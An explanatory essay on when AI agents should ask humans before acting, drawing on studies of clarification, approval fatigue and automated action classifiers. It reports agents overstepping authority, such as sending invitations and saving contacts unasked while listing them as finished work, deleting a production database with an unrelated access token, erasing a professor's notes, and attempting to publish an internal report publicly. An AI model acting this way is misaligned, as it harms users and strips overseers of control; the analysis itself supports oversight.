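Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions. The mentor can avoid some of these without recognizing the danger, because they would be too complicated or unfamiliar for a person to try. A human who only approves or rejects an agent's proposals lacks this protection, because she might approve a dangerous plan that she would never have come up with herself.

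## Do today's AI agents resemble the agents in these models?

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are language models connected to tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Developers do not normally build in the candidate objectives, probabilities and averaging rule used in the earlier examples. The theory applies to such an agent only as far as its behavior depends on the same quantities: how unsure it is about what the user wants, how much a mistake would matter, and how large the downside of asking is.

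### How language models come to ask questions

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it to imitate demonstrations, to write answers that people rate highly and, for agents, to complete tasks. None of this training requires the model to have an explicit probability distribution over what the user wants. The model may still represent uncertainty about this internally, but training encourages it to ask questions only if asking improves its score.

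Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that training on human ratings usually rewards a single response. The benefit of a clarifying question comes only in a later response, so this training favors guessing over asking.

Some researchers therefore reward good questions directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly measures how far a reply shifts the model's probabilities toward the user's true goal.

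Training of this general kind can work well. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 86% of vague instructions, and was right about whether a question was needed 84% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

These rewards resemble the value of information, but in Li and colleagues' method the training program calculates them using the correct answers, which the finished model doesn't have. The model may simply have learned to ask in situations similar to those where asking earned a reward.

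### An assistant built as an assistance game

AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues built, is much closer to the theory. It helps a human build a house in a game based on Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either brings the building closer to the plan, and lose one when either makes it worse.

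Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, which an observer could easily have mistaken for caution.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Part of its neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each position, which gives an explicit distribution over candidate objectives. Another part predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves.

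With a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

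This is good evidence that explicit value uncertainty can work with a huge number of candidate objectives. But it shows little about deference, because the assistant can't ask questions and the human has no off switch. Misplaced blocks are also easy to remove, so the assistant has little reason to wait.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, where the moves are chat messages and only the human knows the task at the start. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained one language model to choose between acting and asking, and another to choose between trusting and overseeing it. With penalties for both unsafe actions and oversight, the two models learned to concentrate oversight on risky steps.

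When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search from their finished assistant and let the network choose moves directly, it performed just as well. A network can apparently learn to act as if it were doing a calculation that it no longer carries out. So a language model's questions could depend on how much asking is worth even if the model never explicitly calculates that. Checking whether it asks more when asking is worth more is a better test than looking for an explicit calculation.

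### Do agents ask more when asking is worth more?

If an agent asks questions because the answers are valuable, how often it asks should depend on its uncertainty, the stakes and the drawbacks of asking, and it should ask less when it can find the answer itself. If it asks out of habit, how often it asks could instead depend on the wording of the prompt or the software around the model, and might not change with the stakes.

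In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognize ambiguous questions also ask for clarification. Of their 1,000 factual questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, the models almost always answered, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

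This looks like a habit of answering, which Su and Cardie attribute to training that rewards direct answers. But guessing may be reasonable here, because a wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm and the user can easily rephrase the question. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and all ten, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Agents ask more questions on longer tasks, though some ask far more than others. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and let agents question a simulated user. On office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 18%.

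Pu and colleagues also varied how much a question would seem to inconvenience the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described the user as sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The model asked most often when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, and least often when it could infer the information and the user was busy.

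The theory predicts this pattern. However, the prompt about the waiting user also told the agent not to guess, and the prompt about the executive told it to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The agent could have produced the same result by following these instructions. A better test would state how disruptive an interruption would be and let the agent decide when to ask.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on 48 tasks, each in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. Since the tasks were the same, this suggests that many questions depended on something other than what the user wanted. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a harness can also affect what an agent notices.

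Huang and colleagues also removed different parts of the instructions or made them ambiguous. When they did this to the constraints, such as which files were off limits, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have prevented few of these violations.

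Judging an agent by a rule it never saw is harsh, but people often leave rules unstated. The agents may not have considered that such a rule could exist. If so, in the theory's terms, the right objective was missing from their list of possible objectives, so they had no reason to ask.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions for three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents' reports then met the original questioner's needs less well, although their citations were about as reliable as before. The agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training, often even when they had recognized that something was missing. In this respect they resemble one of the robots Benavoli and colleagues simulated, which kept only the most probable utility function and never deferred.

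### Acting beyond the user's authority

An agent that doesn't ask may do things the user never authorized. To measure this, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks for *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each designed with a permitted way to finish and some tempting extra actions. In one task, a user wants a poll to find a meeting time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the poll but also looked up the voters' profiles, sent four people calendar invitations in the user's name, and saved their email addresses to its memory. Its final message listed the invitations and the saved summary as finished work.

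Cao and colleagues tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most tasks did not require it. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, partly because it did little, like the Minecraft assistant that built almost nothing. It completed the task in only 27% of runs.

These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues revised tasks until test models overstepped in at least two of eight runs. They sent tasks that still failed their checks to a human reviewer. Some of the boundaries are also debatable. In the polling task, for example, the user asked for a follow-up that suited how well the team knew each other, which gives the agent some reason to look at the profiles.

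In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, with low and high reasoning effort. Agents could ask a simulated user questions, but the user never spoke first. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for each combination of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

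### Confidence, indifference or error?

An agent might overstep because it is confident that the user would approve. It might not care about asking first, so doubt about the user's wishes has no effect on whether it goes ahead. Or it might make a mistake, such as misreading the request.

Random mistakes don't explain the results well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of its runs on Cao and colleagues' tasks. If each run had an independent 57% chance of overstepping, the model would have overstepped at least once in four attempts on about 97% of the tasks. It did so on only 66%, so it overstepped repeatedly on some tasks and never on others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, more reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

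However, an agent that misread the same request every time would produce a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues had three language models classify the first unauthorized action in each of 600 runs. The models judged 85% of these actions to be useful for the task and to show no sign of error. This is weak evidence, because the models gave nearly every action the same label and, after correcting for that, agreed barely more than chance would predict.

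It is harder to tell whether agents overstep because they are confident the user would approve or because they are indifferent to harm. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that weighed the harm should have overstepped clearly less often when the action was directly harmful, unless it was almost certain of the user's approval and so expected little harm in either case.

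The timing of the questions doesn't settle the matter either. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The simulated user refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed, so asking may have prevented some oversteps. Agents may also have asked more often on tasks where they were already less likely to overstep. In 68% of the runs with both a question and an overstep, every question came after the first unauthorized action. Those agents may have had no doubts about that action, or had doubts and gone ahead anyway.

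Cao and colleagues' polling task reveals even less about this, because none of its ten tools lets the agent ask the user anything.

An experimenter could test this more directly by asking the agent, just before it acts, how likely the user is to approve, and by varying the potential harm and the burden of checking with the user. A confident agent would report a high probability, and would start checking with the user when that probability fell or the harm grew. An indifferent agent would report doubt and go ahead anyway, just as Su and Cardie's models answered questions they could classify as ambiguous.

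A confident agent and an indifferent one need different fixes. The confident agent needs a better idea of what users allow. That would not be enough for the indifferent agent, because it already goes ahead despite its doubts. It needs training that makes it act on those doubts, or a control that stops it until someone approves.

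## How informative are the human answers that deployed agents receive?

Making an agent wait for approval prevents harm only if the person it asks refuses harmful actions. In the condition for asking, h is the probability that she stops a bad action and f is the probability that she stops a good one. Recent studies of coding agents give rough estimates of both, and the estimate for h is low.

### Testers who approved a dangerous command

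The most direct measurement comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains why its coding agent will ask users for permission less often. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked with the agent and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

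The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first and its rate never fell below 20%, so even at its worst it was more reliable than these testers were at the start.

With this many testers, chance could have moved the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way, but the rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful, and harmful commands may be harder to spot in real work.

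The decline during sessions is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it was justifying a product change.

In normal use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of these people click by reflex, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. The figure is better evidence about f, because if nearly all commands are harmless, users can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

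People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players caught 66.3% of threats on average, but the game warned them about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work. Many players also blocked safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

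### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call it "approval fatigue" when users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect it to research on automation going back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at important moments, training to recognize fatigue, and rotating reviewers. Their position paper does not test whether these measures would raise h.

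An experiment with a coding agent suggests that people may stay alert only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

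In another two tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these failures, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and participants fixed defects at about the same overall rate before and after a visible failure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a failure briefly makes people more careful.

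An agent could not have estimated h here by asking participants how sure they were. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of that difference must be the time the repair took.

Careless approvals could also mislead an agent that learns from them. If the agent overestimates how carefully a person checked its proposals, it will treat the approvals as stronger evidence than they are. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight.

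### What the measured rates imply for asking

Suppose that a command has a 1% chance of being harmful, in which case it loses 1,000, and that it otherwise gains 10. These stakes are illustrative, since Anthropic did not measure them. Suppose also that the user refuses 3% of good commands. In the notation of the condition, p = 0.01, L = 1,000, G = 10 and f = 0.03. Before subtracting the cost of asking, asking beats running the command by

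0.01 × h × 1,000 − 0.99 × 0.03 × 10 = 10h − 0.297.

| Share of harmful commands the user stops (h) | Advantage of asking | Chance of harm after a yes | Chance of harm after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as late in a session | 0.20 | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| 13.6%, as in the whole study | 1.06 | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| 90%, a hypothetical careful user | 8.70 | 0.10% | 23% |

If one unit is a minute of the user's time, the command saves her ten minutes and a disaster loses her about two working days. The agent should then ask a question when it would take up less than about a minute of her time at the study's overall rate, or less than 12 seconds at the late-session rate. With the careful user, the limit is almost nine minutes.

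At these stakes, running the command without asking is worth −0.1 on average, so an agent that could not ask would do slightly better to drop it. In each row, asking gains 0.1 less over dropping the command than over running it without asking.

At the study's overall rate, a yes lowers the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.89%, while a no raises it to 4.4%. About 96% of refusals are therefore false alarms. The agent should still obey them, because a 4.4% chance of losing 1,000 is much worse than giving up a likely gain of 10.

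The result depends heavily on how common harmful commands are. If only one in a thousand is harmful and nothing else changes, asking is worth −0.16 at the study's overall rate. The agent should run the command without asking, even if asking itself has no downside, because refusals of good commands lose more value than the few correct refusals save. The user would have to stop about 30% of harmful commands for asking to be no worse than running the command unasked. Greater vigilance would not help if it also produced many false alarms. If a user caught every harmful command but blocked one good command in five, asking would be worth about −1.

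### Why answers about plans may be more informative

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

An agent learns little from an answer that is nearly always yes. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.19 bits if 3% of answers are no, and at most 0.96 bits if 39% are. The agent may learn less than this about whether a plan is good, and it would learn nothing about that if the user decided by tossing a coin.

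A better reason to expect useful answers about plans is that whether a plan is right depends largely on what the user wants, which she usually knows better than the agent does. A command's safety often depends on what it will do to files she has never opened, so users approving single commands are often like the human in Garber and colleagues' file example, who could not see which kind of code she was approving.

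Users also seem to put more effort into plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, but many drafted and revised plans with it beforehand, partly to have less to correct later. One said he might write the crucial piece of code himself if the plan kept missing the point.

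In the same interviews, several developers judged the finished work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Approval of a plan may therefore be good evidence about the goal but poor evidence about the steps that follow.

The 39% rejection rate also doesn't show how often users catch bad plans. They may reject a plan to request a small change, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) offers a more direct test, in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of its six plans were flawed. Among participants who could not edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted the flawed ones and about the same share distrusted the flawless ones, so their distrust didn't indicate which plans were bad. Participants who could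 edit the plans improved one flawed plan on average, but made all three flawless ones worse.

This is serious evidence against the idea that people review plans well, but it may not apply to the plans that developers see. The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants had no special knowledge of what the user wanted. Some flaws were technical, such as putting two currency trades into one step when the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The experiment suggests that people are poor at spotting such flaws, but it doesn't show how well they notice that a plan serves the wrong goal.

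### Human review in medicine and public services

Some reviewers do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked earlier readings of mammograms from 220 women. Each earlier reading came from either another radiologist or an AI system. The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones (5%). With the stakes in the worked example, asking a reviewer with these rates would be worth about 4.3.

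Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong reading when it came from the AI. Telling them who had made the first reading also raised their correction rate by about 40%. These radiologists could examine the mammogram themselves, whereas a user approving a command often sees little besides the command. They also saw errors often, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer. They might be less alert in ordinary screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer.

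Even specialists with the evidence in front of them can follow a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 45% among the most experienced. The experimenters chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't show how often real systems mislead radiologists.

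Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course helped.

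People in public services do not always accept an algorithm's recommendations. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran experiments on public-sector decisions, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no greater deference to algorithms than to human experts. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. However, disregarding a score is not the same as correcting it, and reviewers may use their judgment in the wrong cases.

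Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a study in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. The noisily rational model predicts the opposite, since a person in that model makes the fewest mistakes when the most is at stake. If reviewers of AI agents behave like these monitors, an average value of h will overstate how much harm they prevent.

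Review can still be part of a system that works well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which some child protection workers had access to an algorithm while deciding which cases to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the workers paid better attention to information that complemented the algorithm. This is strong evidence that people with an algorithm can do better than people alone, but it does not show how often the workers caught the algorithm's mistakes.

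A Swedish trial with 105,934 women shows how a system can use less human attention without worse results. For about half of the women, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which are found between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial established that the AI-supported system was no worse than double reading on interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the system detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

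A coding agent could concentrate its questions in the same way. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, and the agent can identify 10% of its commands that include 90% of the harmful ones. Each command in that group then has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. With the earlier stakes and a user who stops 13.6% of harmful commands, each question about this group is worth 0.93 before its cost, compared with −0.16 for a question about a command chosen at random. The user would also see a tenth as many prompts, so she should pay more attention to each one.

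## How costly is waiting, and how reversible are actions, in real deployments?

An agent that can identify its riskiest commands must still decide whether to ask before running each one. That depends on how long it would wait for an answer and how much of a mistake people could undo. The best public data on both come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used its models in late 2025 and early 2026.

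The study uses data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in, but nearly all of the work was programming. The API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude, covers more kinds of work. There, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, such as editing a file or sending an email, but could not link them into sessions.

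For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect it. Claude could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. A coding job with hundreds of file edits counts for far more in the API sample than a job with three steps. The figures are still useful as rough estimates, but only for Anthropic's models.

### How long would a question wait?

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

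If the agent asks a question after 45 seconds, the user is probably still at her screen and can answer at once, but after 45 minutes she may well be in a meeting. This suggests that delay was a minor problem for most questions and a serious one for a few long runs. This is an inference, because Anthropic timed how long the agent worked, not how long it waited for replies.

Users' choices are further evidence about the burden of questions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Many experienced users apparently found that approving each action took more effort than it was worth. The increase may overstate how much individuals changed their minds, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Claude Code also required manual approval by default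 at the time, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent and had moved from approving actions to stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

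Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is irreversible, because an interruption usually comes after the action has begun. Interrupting prevents harm only if the harm builds up slowly or people can undo what has already happened.

On the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Part of the gap probably reflects the number of steps. If each approval takes ten seconds, a 400-step project needs more than an hour of attention. If mistakes on complex tasks also do more harm, people are supervising less often on the tasks where supervision would be more useful.

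Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that responded to the value of information would do this, since a complex request usually leaves more unsaid. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments, and that features such as its planning mode may have affected the result. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%, so it asked more often about what the user wanted than about whether to go ahead.

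### Why 0.8% can matter more than the rest

Only about 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. If that figure is roughly right, people could have corrected nearly everything these agents did, and an agent would seldom need to ask before acting. But the few irreversible actions may account for most of the expected harm.

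Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, and makes a mistake in 1% of each kind. A reversible mistake takes someone five minutes to notice and undo. An irreversible one loses 2,000 minutes, or about four working days. The expected losses are then

reversible: 992 × 0.01 × 5 = 49.6 minutes

irreversible: 8 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 160 minutes.

The eight irreversible actions carry 76% of the expected harm. The result depends on how much worse an irreversible mistake is:

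| Loss from an irreversible mistake, relative to a reversible one | Share of expected harm from the 0.8% |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7% |
| 100 times | 45% |
| 400 times | 76% |
| 1,000 times | 89% |

The irreversible actions account for more than half of the harm once mistakes on them are at least 124 times as bad as mistakes on other actions. Their share would be smaller if agents made fewer mistakes on them, perhaps by checking more carefully.

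Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and she never refuses a good action. Asking about the 992 reversible actions would take 992 minutes and save only 49.6 minutes even if she caught every mistake. Asking about the other eight would take eight minutes and save about 22 minutes, even if she caught only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

The share of tool calls that are irreversible also understates the share of tasks that include an irreversible call. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 100-call task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain tasks.

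An agent can limit its questions to irreversible actions only if it can recognize them. That can be difficult, because the same delete command may be harmless on a system that keeps old copies and disastrous on one that doesn't.

### Overnight runs and automated review

Agents have since begun working unattended for longer. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning.

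Suppose the agent had stopped at 10:10 p.m. to ask a question and the engineer had answered at 7 a.m. In the earlier example, where one command in a hundred would lose about two working days, asking a careful user was worth at most 8.7 minutes of her time. If each hour of delay lost her the equivalent of one minute, the wait would lose her about 8.8 minutes, slightly more than asking was worth. By the same calculation, an agent working during the day should ask, because the wait would be shorter.

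In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier, rather than the user, the default reviewer of each action in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would soon work the same way.

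Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default, according to Vorwerck. An automated check removes most of the delay because it is available all night. In the study where the testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But the agent can learn little from the check about what the user wants beyond what she has already written, so it can't replace asking her about her goal.

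Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The lower rate under automated review is encouraging but not conclusive, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The rates also don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions.

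Some users still check actions they could not easily undo. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he verifies each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure, after weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers, so they may be more careful than most, but it also advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally.

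### The database that an agent deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the real data, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

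The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, and that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands without approval. But the token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API did not require confirmation.

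All three conditions for deference seem to have held. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, could have said at once that he didn't want the database deleted. A routine task in a test environment could presumably have waited for his reply, and the volume could still have been deleted afterwards.

The agent apparently either had too little doubt or did not tend to act on it. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also said that it should have asked first, in a passage that *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also quotes. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events.

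If the explanation is right, the crucial uncertainty was about a fact, what the volume contained. An agent certain that it held only test data could have gone ahead even if it was very unsure of Crane's goals. But with even a 1% chance that the agent was wrong about the data, asking would have been worthwhile. The incident caused a 30-hour crisis, or 1,800 minutes, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 18 minutes, far more than a short question would take.

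The deletion turned out to be reversible because Railway kept disaster backups at another site. At first, PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

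Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted it immediately. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. This reduces the harm from a mistaken deletion without making the agent more cautious, but as with Alice's refundable hotel booking, it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

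### Lecture notes and a television series

A similar incident in November 2026 involved no programming. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted University of Chicago professor William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his constitutional law notes. Baude knew whether he wanted to keep them, and renumbering pages is rarely urgent, so the conditions for asking seem to have held here too. Claude later attributed the deletion to its own carelessness. The files were recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps copies of deleted files.

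The loss of a season of Swedish television is much weaker evidence about AI agents. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed sources, who said that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server.

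The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. This account is better supported, since it comes from an investigation and TV4's programme director discussed the loss on the record. If it is correct, there was no agent that could have deferred a decision. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, we still cannot tell which condition was missing. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent was doing on the server.

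The loss was only partly reversible, whoever deleted the series. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that the deletion destroyed hundreds of days of work. TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027.

Backups can restore deleted files, as in these recoveries, but they don't make agents safe, because they can't undo the disclosure of information. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent inside the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it. If the agent had published the report, Anthropic could have removed the page but not any copies that others had made.

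### Coding, driving and military targeting

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. It is unusually well suited to human oversight because people can run code and compare versions before releasing anything. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The conditions for deference also differ when an agent controls something physical.

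| | Coding | Driving | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a person's answer add? | What the software should do, but often little about a single command | Where to go and how to balance speed and comfort, but little about a sudden hazard | Orders and limits on acceptable harm, but few new facts if the person sees only the system's evidence |
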